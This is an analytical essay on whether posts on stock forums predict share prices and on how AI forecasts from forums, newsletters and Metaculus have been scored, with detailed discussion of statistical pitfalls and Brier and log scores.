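The easiest mistake in testing whether posts predict share prices is to use information that a trader could not have had at the time. Buz and de Melo built a portfolio of the shares discussed most on WallStreetBets, Reddit's forum for high-risk trading. The portfolio grew about 200% over three years and 480% over the last year. Wildi objects that they chose the shares by their popularity during the same period over which they measured growth. People talk about shares that have risen sharply, so a list drawn up at the end of a boom will include many that did well.

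Deleted posts raise a similar problem. Buz and de Melo left out everything that posters or moderators had deleted. This excludes spam, but it may also exclude recommendations that people took down after they failed. A trader reading the forum at the time would have seen those recommendations.

Testing many signals produces some successes by luck. Wildi fitted 3,744 models of the forum's research posts, varying the time horizon, the shares included and the features of each post. At the usual 5% threshold, luck alone should make about 187 look significant, though the number could be much higher or lower because the models overlap heavily. The posters' advice was a significant predictor in 717 models, but the price moved against the advice in 543 of those and with it in only 174. Someone who had run only a few of those 174 could have reported that following the advice worked.

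Price pressure is harder to rule out. If enough readers buy a share because of a post, they push up its price, and the post appears to have predicted a rise that it caused. The usual sign of this is that the price falls back once the buying stops, so researchers follow the price for weeks or months. They also check whether posts predict company news, such as profits above analysts' forecasts, because forum members can't raise a company's profits by buying its shares.

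Shares rise more often than they fall, so a later price rise is weak evidence that a buy recommendation was skillful. The website that carries LeCompte's *Wallstreetbets Contributors and Users Skilled?* also grades well-known market commentators. By November 20, 2026, it had scored 1,206 predictions made by 42 of them since 2022, and 41% were right. Always predicting a rise would have been right 62% of the time, and only one of the 42 did better.

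### Message boards, Twitter and Seeking Alpha

The economists Werner Antweiler and Murray Frank ran the first large test in *Is All That Talk Just Noise?* (2004). They classified about 1.5 million messages that users of Yahoo! Finance and another message board posted in 2000 about 45 companies in two Dow Jones indexes. A burst of messages about a company predicted a slightly lower return the next day, but the effect was too small to cover trading costs. The messages were more useful for predicting how much a price would swing, which can help traders price options but not decide whether to buy or sell the share.

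In *Twitter Mood Predicts the Stock Market* (2011), Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng scored almost ten million tweets from 2008 for moods such as calm and happiness, and reported that calm predicted the Dow Jones index a few days later. Their best model got the direction of the index right on 86.7% of days, but they tested it on only 15 trading days in December 2008, so it was right on 13 of them. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about once in 270 attempts. The researchers had also tried seven measures of mood at seven time lags, and the three test weeks fell in the middle of a financial crisis.

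Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav tried to reproduce the result in 2017. They found a similar pattern in part of the original period, but outside it Twitter mood did not help forecast the index. A real effect could fade as traders learn to exploit it, but the original test was so small that luck is the simpler explanation.

The strongest early evidence that online investors can predict share prices came from Seeking Alpha, a website that publishes long articles by its users. *Wisdom of Crowds* (Hailiang Chen, Prabuddha De and colleagues, 2014) measured the share of negative words in the site's articles and comments from 2005 to 2012. When that share was one percentage point higher in articles about a company, the company's abnormal return over the next three months was about 0.4% lower. Negative words also predicted disappointing profits, which is hard to explain if the articles were only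 moving prices. However, Seeking Alpha's editors review articles before publication, so this is better evidence for moderated amateur research than for open forums.

*The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter, Seeking Alpha and StockTwits, a site for short posts about shares. It covers 1,500 companies from 2012 to 2021 and measures each company's daily attention (its share of all messages) and sentiment (how bullish the messages were).

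The three platforms agreed on which companies to discuss but hardly at all on whether to be bullish about them. One common factor explained 67% of the variation across the platforms in attention and 38.8% in sentiment. Three identical series would give 100% and three unrelated ones 33.3%. The correlation between StockTwits and Twitter was 0.595 for attention and only 0.125 for sentiment. Removing the influence of news, company announcements and recent returns barely changed these results.

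Part of the disagreement over sentiment must come from measurement, since tone is harder to judge than messages are to count, and different software labeled the posts on each platform. But the same split appeared among groups of users on StockTwits, where one program labeled all the posts. These results fit the skeptics' view that crowds copy one another, but only in which topics they discuss. A surge of posts about a company is mostly evidence that the company is in the public eye, and a surge on three platforms at once is little more informative than a surge on one.

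Sentiment predicted the next day's return, but only slightly. One standard deviation more bullishness (a fairly ordinary change) on Twitter went with an abnormal return 0.022% higher, and the same change on Seeking Alpha went with one 0.078% higher. The tone of Dow Jones newswire stories had an effect of about 0.08%, so online opinion was at best about as informative as the professional press. Trading costs would make a next-day gain that small hard to keep. Combining the three platforms gave an effect in the middle of their range, so it did not beat using the best one alone.

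By contrast, when attention on StockTwits was one standard deviation higher, the returns that followed were 0.14% lower, mostly for small and medium-sized companies. Antweiler and Frank found a similar pattern two decades earlier.

In May 2019 StockTwits raised its limit from 140 characters per message to 1,000, and the results offer some support for the view that design matters. Over the following year the effect of sentiment on next-day returns rose by 0.07 percentage points, from a base of 0.03, while the effect on Twitter and Seeking Alpha did not change. The increase came from long messages, and the users who wrote more were those who described themselves as professionals or as moderately experienced. The new limit probably helped by giving people who already knew something room to explain it, rather than by making anyone better informed.

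### WallStreetBets before and after GameStop

WallStreetBets dates from 2012 and describes itself as a place for making money and being amused. Much of it is jokes and screenshots of huge gains or losses. Users can also label a post "due diligence", which is supposed to mean a researched argument for buying or selling a share, and they are expected to say what they have bet themselves. These posts are the most likely on the forum to contain real information.

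Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2021), in *Place your bets?*, studied research posts on the forum just as it became famous. According to LeCompte, their first draft covered 2,340 posts about 612 companies from 2018 to 2020, of which 1,878 recommended buying. The recommended shares beat similar ones by 1.12% by the end of the next day, 3.92% after a month and 6.17% after 13 weeks. Their prices did not fall back, which is evidence against the gains coming from temporary buying pressure. Recommendations to sell earned roughly nothing. Bradley and colleagues concluded in the draft that the posters and their readers were both "skilled".

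Those returns did not include trading costs, which can be high for the small, volatile companies that the forum's users prefer. Even so, 6% in a quarter is far more than anything in the Twitter data, and large enough to leave a profit after quite high costs.

The forum grew from about 1.7 million members to 8.5 million in January 2021, during a surge in GameStop's share price. Hedge funds had bet heavily against the company, and the shares sold short reached about 140% of those available, according to *Essays in Asset Pricing* (Ma, 2023). (The figure can pass 100% because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it again.) Users noticed that if the price rose, the funds would have to buy shares to limit their losses, which would push the price up further in what is called a short squeeze. GameStop's shares went from $17.35 on January 5 to a peak of $483 on January 28.

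Adding data from the months after the squeeze reversed the conclusion. *Place Your Bets?* (2024), the final version in the *Review of Financial Studies*, reports that research posts predicted returns and news about companies' cash flows before the squeeze but did not predict returns after it. Alpha Architect, an investment research blog, gives figures from an April 2023 draft, which covered 5,015 posts from July 2018 to June 2021. Before the squeeze, each additional buy recommendation was associated with a return 5.17% higher over the next month. Without GameStop and the cinema chain AMC, the figure was 2.33%.

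More than half of the original effect therefore came from two shares. Some posts about them probably appeared in the weeks before the squeeze, so the month after posting included the spike. People who recommended GameStop in December 2020 may have foreseen the squeeze, but that counts as one successful forecast, however many posts mentioned it. The 2.33% is a fairer estimate of how well the forum's posts predicted share prices in general.

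The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to a change in the forum's culture after the squeeze, as members turned from valuing companies to looking for the next GameStop. The proportion of research posts about price pressure (buying a share to force its price up) rose by 165%, and the proportion about shares already attracting attention rose by 75%. Alpha Architect reports that coverage of heavily shorted companies increased by "nearly 500%". The loss of accuracy was concentrated in posts about price pressure and attention-grabbing shares.

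After the squeeze, the posts also stopped predicting good news about the companies. In the 2023 draft, buy recommendations from that period tended to come before analysts lowered their profit forecasts. A decline in the posts themselves fits this better than the rival explanation, that professional investors began to watch the forum after January 2021 and prices absorbed anything useful within minutes. Faster price changes would remove the profit without making the posts any worse. However, the period after the squeeze lasted only about five months and came at the end of a frenzy.

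Evidence from other sites also suggests that newcomers made posts less informative. Cookson and colleagues found that before the squeeze, a one-standard-deviation increase in bullishness across their three platforms was associated with a next-day return 0.111% higher. Afterwards the effect fell by 0.125 percentage points, which eliminated it. On StockTwits, the decline came from people who had joined since the start of 2020, while established users' posts remained as informative as before. The decline was greatest for heavily shorted companies and almost absent elsewhere. Hasso, Mueller and colleagues (2021) also found in brokerage records that the profile of people trading GameStop changed during the frenzy.

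### Why studies of the same forum disagree

Several other researchers have tested whether posts on WallStreetBets predict share prices, and have rated the posts anywhere from as good as a bank to worthless. The table below compares the main results.

| Study | What it tested | Measure of success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Place Your Bets?* | Research posts, 2018–21 | Later returns and company news | Informative until January 2021, then not |
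| *Democratisation of retail trading* (2024) | 9,868 buy signals on large companies, 2018–22 | Plain price change over three months | Level with the best banks |
| Chacon and colleagues (2023) | 221,255 buy and sell recommendations, 2012–21 | Risk-adjusted return of buying one group and shorting the other | No profit |
| Wildi | 3,650 hand-checked research posts, 2017–21 | Returns over 1 to 26 weeks, with controls | Nothing reliable, and negative in 2021 |

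The most favorable result comes from Buz and de Melo, who compared forum posts with recommendations from the 20 investment banks that had published the most. They filtered 1.6 million posts down to 222,301 forward-looking ones, and counted a buy signal when bullish posts about a company outnumbered bearish ones by at least 50% on a given day. Prices rose over the next three months after 64.8% of the signals, and only two banks did better. The average gain was 8.2%, against 9.2% for the best bank. The forum had also recommended 27 of the 56 best-performing shares, and seven banks had recommended more of them.

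These gains are raw price changes, not adjusted for the market's overall rise. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 80% between the start of 2018 and the start of 2022, or roughly 3.7% every three months. Buying the whole index would therefore have earned nearly half of the forum's 8.2%. Much of the rest may be a reward for risk, because the forum's users favour volatile shares, which tend to rise faster than the market in good years. The banks' results are also easy to beat. In the earlier version, Buz and de Melo's *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023), the typical bank's recommendations gained about 4.1% in three months, barely more than the index.

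The choice of companies also uses information from the future. The researchers used the S&P 500's membership as of March 2022, and companies often join the index because their shares have soared. Tesla, one of the 56 star performers, joined only in December 2020. An investor in 2018 couldn't have known which companies would be in the index in 2022. The banks had the same advantage, but the forum probably gained more from it because it talked about Tesla constantly.

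The 9,868 signals are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they concern only 231 companies, about 43 signals each, and many of the three-month windows overlap. The results changed between versions too. The 2023 version put the forum's success rate at 69.9% and reported that share prices rose within three months of every Goldman Sachs buy recommendation, which is hard to believe because the bank made hundreds. The journal article dropped that claim, and no bank or forum signal in it has a success rate above 70%.

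Both versions give the same figures for the effect of the GameStop squeeze. The proportion of the forum's buy signals that preceded a rise fell from 79% before 2021 to 55% during 2021, while the banks' results held steady or improved. These figures may come from the older calculation, because the main results changed between versions and these did not. They agree in direction with Bradley and colleagues' findings. The forum's average gain fell much less, from 8.2% to 7.3%.

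According to Alpha Architect, Ryan Chacon, Thibaut Morillon and Ruixiang Wang simulated buying every share that the forum recommended and shorting every share it advised selling, with holding periods from a day to a year. The profit disappeared when they adjusted for risk, and no version earned a return distinguishable from zero. Leaving out 2021 made little difference.

They also looked at the 40 most frequent posters, to check whether a few people had skill. In the two days after a post, the average abnormal return was 14.86% for the best of the 40, −14.73% for the worst and −0.38% for the median. Luck alone would produce a roughly symmetrical spread like this. The result doesn't rule out skill on the forum, since posting often is a poor sign of it. Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021* quotes a suggestion by Bradley and his co-authors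 that capable investors could still pick out the better research, but this remains untested.

Wildi disagrees with Bradley and colleagues, although both studies used research posts and looked separately at the period before 2021. Wildi read every candidate post and rejected about 40%, for example because they gave no specific reason for the forecast. Before 2021, the remaining posts had no reliable link with later returns. In 2021 the link was negative once Wildi excluded GameStop, AMC, BlackBerry and Nokia, the "meme stocks" that the forum had made famous.

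The two methods differ in ways that probably matter. Wildi measured returns from 24 hours after each post, which leaves out the first-day jump. Wildi also used logarithmic returns, which treat doubling and halving as equal and opposite. If one share doubles and another halves, the average log return is zero, but someone who had put the same amount into each would have gained 25%. On a forum whose users favor long shots, that choice could erase a modest gain. Wildi mentions the different samples and control variables, and notes that the earlier effect was barely statistically significant. Wildi concludes that the effect, if it exists, is small.

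The evidence is more consistent for the forum as a whole than for its research posts. Wildi found that abnormal returns usually rose before a burst of posts and fell quickly afterwards, so members were mostly reacting to prices. *Wisdom of the Crowds or Ignorance of the Masses?* (2023) reports the same pattern, which was clearest for meme stocks. In *Social contagion and asset prices*, Semenova and Winkler (2021) traced users' bullishness partly to past returns and partly to other users' mood, much as information cascade theory would suggest.

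Wildi also tested whether changes in the forum's sentiment helped to forecast daily returns for the 22 shares it discussed most. They helped for all four meme stocks, at every time lag tested from one to ten days. Among the other shares, only those of Snapchat's parent company showed a fairly consistent result. The remaining 17 had five scattered positive results in 68 tests, and chance alone should produce three or four.

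Two findings look more favorable. Ma concludes that activity on WallStreetBets can predict returns over ten days, and Cookson and colleagues found that heavy attention on the forum preceded higher returns the next day, the opposite of the pattern on StockTwits. But they found that the forum's sentiment predicted nothing, so the most likely explanation is that members were buying the stocks they discussed.

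A trader would have had trouble profiting from social media sentiment. The BUZZ investment fund holds the 75 large American companies with the most bullish social media coverage. From April 2021 to March 2024 it returned −3.58%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 11.58% (both figures appear to be yearly averages). This is only one fund over three years, and it started soon after the peak of the meme-stock craze, but it traded on live posts with real money, so its managers couldn't pick winners in hindsight.

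### What carries over to forecasts about AI

Predicting share prices better than the market does is much harder than beating a 50% guess. If members of an AI forum correctly believe that a lab's next model will be excellent, but investors believe it too, the share price of the lab's backer already reflects that belief, and the members can't profit by trading on it. The same belief, stated as a 90% probability that the model will top some ranking, could still score much better than a coin flip or a base rate. The poor record of stock forums therefore shows that online crowds rarely know something that well-paid professionals have missed, not that they know nothing.

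Forums can also move share prices, as happened with GameStop, so a forecast may come true partly because members acted on it. This problem doesn't affect most questions about AI, since enthusiasm on Reddit cannot raise a model's score on a fixed test. It can arise when members influence the outcome, such as the price of a thinly traded betting contract or how many people download an app.

Some of the problems with using forum posts to predict share prices apply almost unchanged to AI forecasts. Anyone searching an old AI forum for good predictions will tend to find the ones that people later linked to and praised, while posters may have deleted their failures. A fair test has to save the posts and choose the rules for reading them before the outcome is known. If the pattern from investor sites holds, a week of heavy discussion of one AI lab across every platform is weak evidence of which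 way opinion leans, and even weaker evidence of who is right.

The most useful lesson for AI is that a community's past accuracy may not last when its membership changes. WallStreetBets had a decent record when its research posts came from a smaller group arguing about companies, but that record was useless as a guide to the forum a few months later. Online interest in AI also comes in waves, and a community that quadruples after a famous product launch may have different members with different reasons for posting. Cookson and colleagues' split between old and new users suggests the simple precaution of scoring members separately by when they joined and no longer relying on a community's past accuracy after a sudden influx.

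All of these samples of posts end by March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A long, well-organized research post used to be a sign that someone had at least spent time on it. Anyone can now produce one in seconds with a chatbot, which probably makes it harder to identify the informed minority by how their posts look, on forums about shares or about AI.

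## What forums and Metaculus have scored on AI questions

Forum posts about AI can rarely be checked against an objective measure such as a share price. Someone has to interpret the prediction, and that interpretation often determines whether it is judged correct. As a result, few forum predictions about AI have been scored, and the scores are somewhat unreliable. Metaculus has a larger and more reliable scoring record because its questions come with written resolution criteria, but most published analysis of its AI forecasts dates from 2023 or earlier.

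### Turning a post into a forecast

To score a post, someone has to pick out the claim, give it a deadline, choose a test for whether it came true and attach a probability. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The deadline is clear, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure the share. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025), part of a yearly series on LessWrong, marks the prediction "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Someone who counted lines at a company that uses AI heavily might have marked it true.

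Amodei also gave no probability, so a scorer has to guess one. If the scorer rules the statement false, reading it as 60% gives a Brier score of 0.36, and reading it as 90% gives 0.81, more than twice the penalty.

People delete failed AI predictions, as they do failed stock tips, but forgetting is probably the bigger problem. While a stock tip succeeds or fails within months, a prediction that AI will transform some profession "within a few years" can't be judged until long after people have stopped reading the thread.

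Graders who know the outcome can mistake a vague 2015 comment for a prescient one, because they unconsciously fill its gaps with what happened. One remedy is to have one person write down the claims and tests without knowing the outcomes, and another judge whether the claims came true. A language model can't easily do the first job for old threads, since its training data usually include the outcomes. An older model whose training data stop before the outcome could do it.

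### Ten-year-old threads on Hacker News

*Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) is the most ambitious grading of forum discussions so far. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, gave a single language model, ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking, the 30 front-page stories from each day of December 2015, along with their comments. For each thread, the model described what became of the topic, picked the most prescient and most wrong comments, and gave individual users letter grades. Karpathy then ranked users by their average grade. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58.

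The launch of OpenAI was the top story on Hacker News on December 11, 2015. Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025) shows 376 comments on that thread and 238 in total on two other AI stories that day. The launch thread scored 10 out of 10, but the score measures how interesting the discussion is in hindsight. Karpathy published no success rate for the thread's predictions or for AI predictions as a group.

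Many of the grades in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* (2025) have nothing to do with forecasting. One user has an A for an accurate account of wartime bombing tactics, and another has a C with the note "no visible prediction". A few entries do concern AI. One commenter earned an A for expecting researchers to use machine learning to search for better model designs, which became a research field. The same commenter earned a B for saying that a certain kind of automatically built system was not yet as good as people, which described 2015 rather than forecasting anything.

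The ranking is also based on few grades per person. The top two users have 25 and 41, but 13 of the next 15 have fewer than ten. Karpathy's formula reduces the effect of luck by pulling people with few grades toward the average, but some of the top users were probably just lucky that month.

jasonthorsness and other Hacker News users discussed the project when it came out, and several found faults in their own grades. One had an A+ for a thread that contained a single short comment by that user. Another was surprised to be on the list at all, having tried for years to avoid making predictions. A third noticed that dull claims aged best, to which someone replied that anybody can predict the sunrise. That reply identifies the main gap in the method. A grade for being right needs comparing with how easy it was to be right, as a skill score does, and the model received no instruction to do that.

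A smaller project failed in the opposite way, because its grader had too little information. The developer of "Hacker News Oracles" describes using a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score the top comments from Hacker News's yearly prediction threads, in a post on frontpage (2026), a site that mirrors the forum. A user pointed out that the model treated predictions about 2025 as still open, although the year was over, and so recorded none as correct. The developer removed 2025 from Hacker News Oracles.

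### Yearly lists and people who grade themselves

LessWrong's yearly review includes verdicts on 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false, counting those marked "mostly" or "likely" false. Nine of the false predictions overestimated AI. The tenth, made in 2023, was that models would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle.

The reviewer calls the list a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot, so it is weaker evidence of hype than it looks. Many of the 12 predictions came from company heads and well-known accounts on X, so the list is also weak evidence about ordinary LessWrong users. Only one prediction included a probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems during 2025. The predictions marked "false" also varied widely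 in how wrong they were. One writer expected an openly available model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter, and it arrived in the fourth.

Reddit's r/singularity, a large forum for AI enthusiasts, also has yearly prediction threads. Nobody appears to have published a systematic scoring of them.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has done more than most to make self-grading possible. In January 2026 Cotra named ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports Cotra's assessment of how these forecasts stood on August 13, made with help from two language models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

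| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict in August | Harder task (20%) | Verdict in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
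| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

These forecasts are much better than those in most forum posts, because each has a date, a probability and a fairly detailed description of the task. Even so, three of the ten verdicts were doubtful. For example, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not yet explain their work well enough to write the paper.

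With only ten questions, those three verdicts change the score a lot. If the year had ended on August 13, and the party and the visual novel counted as done but the paper did not, Cotra's Brier score would be 0.10, which is very good. If all three verdicts were reversed, it would be 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% to every question.

Fable concluded that an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra sided with Sol. Fable also counted the four-minute film as achieved at first, but when Cotra asked for examples, the best the models could find were simple scenes such as fish swimming. Anyone using a language model for this job would do well to ask for the evidence behind each verdict, as Cotra did.

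Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected, mostly because of mathematics. Cotra adds that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI, so the list may exaggerate how fast AI is progressing in general.

Other writers have graded AI forecasts in ways that are hard to compare. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), on LessWrong, gives letter grades, including "probably D" for a prediction about popular AI-written posts, though its author admits to not looking very hard for any. Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum check *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's long 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027. *How did Leo do* (2026) used Claude to check the predictions and Gemini to look for errors, and a reader still corrected a revenue figure. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* acknowledges that one verdict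 depends on how the claim is read. The claim holds if Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, but the post grades a broader version.

Professional commentators keep similar scorecards, with varying results. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts since 2018. Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counts 16 of 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the group's scenario.

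These figures aren't enough to rank the forecasters, because a 48% hit rate would be excellent for long shots but poor for near-certainties. Several of Gary Marcus's correct predictions were that something would not happen, which is usually the safer prediction over one year. A single year also tends to favor either people who expect fast progress or people who expect slow progress. Those who expected less looked good at the end of 2025, but by August 2026 even Cotra's forecasts, which some colleagues had considered too bullish, looked slow.

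This evidence consists of over a hundred scored predictions, chosen by the people who made or collected them, and thousands of letter grades given mostly for good comments. It is not enough to tell whether any forum forecasts AI developments better than chance.

### The first review of Metaculus

On Metaculus, the question writer does the first three of the four steps in advance, and each user supplies the probability. This allowed a reviewer to do an early check of 64 resolved AI questions in July 2021. The reviewer used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaking foundation, describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias toward expecting faster progress.

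Most of the evidence came from 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would occur by luck about 2.5% of the time. They probably were not, so luck is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests.

The community's Brier score on these questions was 0.203, which is better than a coin flip and almost exactly what would be expected if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But 11 of the 41 questions (27%) resolved yes, and someone who forecast 27% every time would have scored 0.196. Any fixed forecast between about 19% and 35% would have matched or beaten the crowd. Nobody knew the right figure beforehand, but a user who assumed that most of these events wouldn't happen in time and always said 30% would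 have done slightly better than the combined forecast of people who had thought about each question.

Some forecasts missed for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. Scores on certain tests hardly rose because nobody seemed to be trying to improve them. In one case, researchers reached the target but didn't submit the result to a journal, which the question required. A forecast about computing costs was wrong because demand from bitcoin miners pushed up the price of graphics chips.

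Another 16 questions asked for a number. The reviewer classed half of the answers as showing faster progress than the community expected and half as showing slower progress, so there was no sign of bias in either direction. But the forecast ranges were far too narrow. The middle half of a forecast should contain the answer about half the time, and it did so for only two of the 16 questions. Luck would produce a result that low only about once in 500 sets of independent questions. Both of those questions asked how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which a trend line can predict fairly well.

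The remaining seven questions were about when something would happen, and six of the events came earlier than expected. That proves little, because a "when" question can settle soon after it opens only if the event comes early. Other AI questions were overdue, and the person who wrote many of them promised to settle up to 40 within weeks but had not done so 18 months later.

### Is 0.207 near chance?

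In 2023, critics described Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts on AI as "near chance", and an analysis put the community's Brier score at 0.237. Metaculus (2023) replied in May that this figure came from a small subset of questions. Its staff scored all 152 resolved questions in its AI categories, including 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date.

On the 64 questions, the community scored 0.207, or 17% less error than always saying 50%. Someone who put 54.5% on the correct outcome every time would get the same score. Metaculus's more elaborate weighted aggregate did better, at 0.182.

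Metaculus argued that this comparison is unfair to the crowd, because even good forecasters score badly on hard questions. When an event has a 50% chance, the ideal forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average whenever the true chance is between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus staff also simulated the questions, with each one coming out "yes" at exactly the probability the community gave it, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

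The reply shows that 0.207 is compatible with good forecasting, but not that the community knew much, since someone who knows only the base rate can also be perfectly calibrated. The 41 older questions suggest that the base rate would have been hard to beat, but Metaculus compared the community only with a forecast of 50% on every question.

*Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* made the one attempt at a harder baseline. It compared the AI forecasts with a version of the rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The community scored 0.210 and the formula 0.285, where lower is better, so the formula did worse than a flat 50%. The community clearly beat this base rate, but a crude base rate can be a bad one. The 27% rule would have done better than the formula, but it uses hindsight, and a fair baseline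 would fall somewhere between the two.

Scores also depend on when the forecast was made. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) points out that the community's score across all subjects was 0.092 for forecasts at resolution and 0.126 for forecasts over the whole time a question was open. Scores on AI questions were worse no matter how close the question was to resolving.

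| Time of forecast | Community, all subjects | Community, AI only | Number of AI questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 46 |
| One month before | 0.112 | 0.205 | 40 |
| Six months before | 0.127 | 0.240 | 21 |
| One year before | 0.145 | 0.254 | 13 |

A year ahead, the community did no better on AI than a coin flip. But that row has only 13 questions, and they differ from the 46 in the top row, so the decline is partly due to the different questions. The forecasts were somewhat informative near the deadline, but there were too few a year out to show anything.

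The community looked better on questions with a number or date for an answer. For these, each user draws a curve showing how likely each value is. Metaculus scored the curves with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns each curve into many yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below 10? below 20?"), gives each one a Brier score and averages them. The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a uniform guess, which spreads probability evenly over the question's allowed range. The staff calculated that luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times.

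Metaculus wrote this assessment of its own product, and a reader asked for the data and code so that someone else could check it. A staff member pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger unfinished project. The staff also cautioned that the AI categories include laws, company funding and the popularity of research fields, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any one subject, such as the arrival of human-level AI.

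### The tournament with prizes

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger test of 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly, and an Open Philanthropy analyst scored the weighted aggregate forecast for each as it stood when the question closed.

Metaculus forecasts in this tournament had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions with a numerical answer. A uniform guess scores zero on this version of the log score. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.701 means that the forecasts typically put about twice as much probability near the true value as a uniform guess would, and a score of 2.17 means almost nine times as much. The median was 0.868, so a few bad misses pulled the average down. About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform guess, and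 Open Philanthropy concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" in the tournament.

A Metaculus employee objected with an example about dice. The sum of two dice can be any whole number from 2 to 12, so a uniform guess gives each total a 1 in 11 chance. Someone who knows the exact odds gives totals from 5 to 9 a higher chance than that and the other totals a lower one. Totals from 5 to 9 come up two times in three, so a perfect forecaster beats the uniform guess only 67% of the time. The tournament's 70% on that measure is therefore not evidence of a weak forecast.

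On the log score, the perfect dice forecaster averages only about 0.13 more than the uniform guess, far below the tournament's 0.701, because dice are hard to predict however much you know. A low score can therefore come from a hard question as well as from a poor forecaster.

A uniform guess can also be very easy to beat, though, so 0.701 is not necessarily impressive. Suppose a question asks for the best score on some AI test next year, allows any answer from 0 to 100, and the best score today is 60. The best score can't go down, so a forecaster can rule out everything below 60 and spread the probability evenly over the rest. This takes no knowledge of AI and gives a log score of 0.92. How far the crowd beats a uniform guess depends heavily on how wide a range the question writer chose, and the tournament analysis includes no tougher baseline.

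The employee also thought it unfair to score forecasts at the moment a question closed. Many tournament questions closed over a year before the answer, while most Metaculus questions stay open until much later. That probably explains part of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17. Within the tournament, the analyst found that a longer wait between closing and the answer made no detectable difference to accuracy, but the estimate was imprecise. The analysis doesn't state its units. If the estimate is per day, as I read it, the score could still rise or fall by about 0.7 for each extra year of waiting, which is as large as the average score.

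Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and the questions with more of them did not get better forecasts either. The analyst suggests that adding people stops helping before 25. That fits the mathematics of averaging, in which each added forecast helps less, but it also fits the skeptics' view that later forecasters mostly follow the forecast already on the screen. The tournament results can't distinguish between these explanations.

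The most interesting result concerns the direction of the errors. For each question, the analyst worked out how much of the forecast's probability lay below the true answer. If the forecasts lean neither way, these percentages should spread evenly from 0 to 100. Over all 69 questions they did, but only because errors in different subjects canceled out:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems.
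- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, though luck could explain that.

The analyst doubted the interpretation that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, partly because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. For example, the questions on computing power included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines.

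Cotra's forecasts for 2025 erred in the opposite direction. Planned Obsolescence records that Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey and underestimated the leading AI companies' annualized revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. This is one person's record for one year, but it is a good reason not to treat the tournament's pattern as a consistent bias that users can correct for.

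A hand-picked mix of Metaculus's top forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of the site's questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. Their average score on questions with a numerical answer was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701, and their forecasts showed no bias. Better forecasters may explain the gap, but only 11 of these numerical questions had resolved, and they were not the same questions as the tournament's.

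### The record since 2023

Most of the tournament's answers came in before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its results describe forecasts made in a quieter period. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a newer figure for Metaculus as a whole, a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. This is close to the site's score of 0.092 at resolution in 2023, so it probably also reflects late forecasts.

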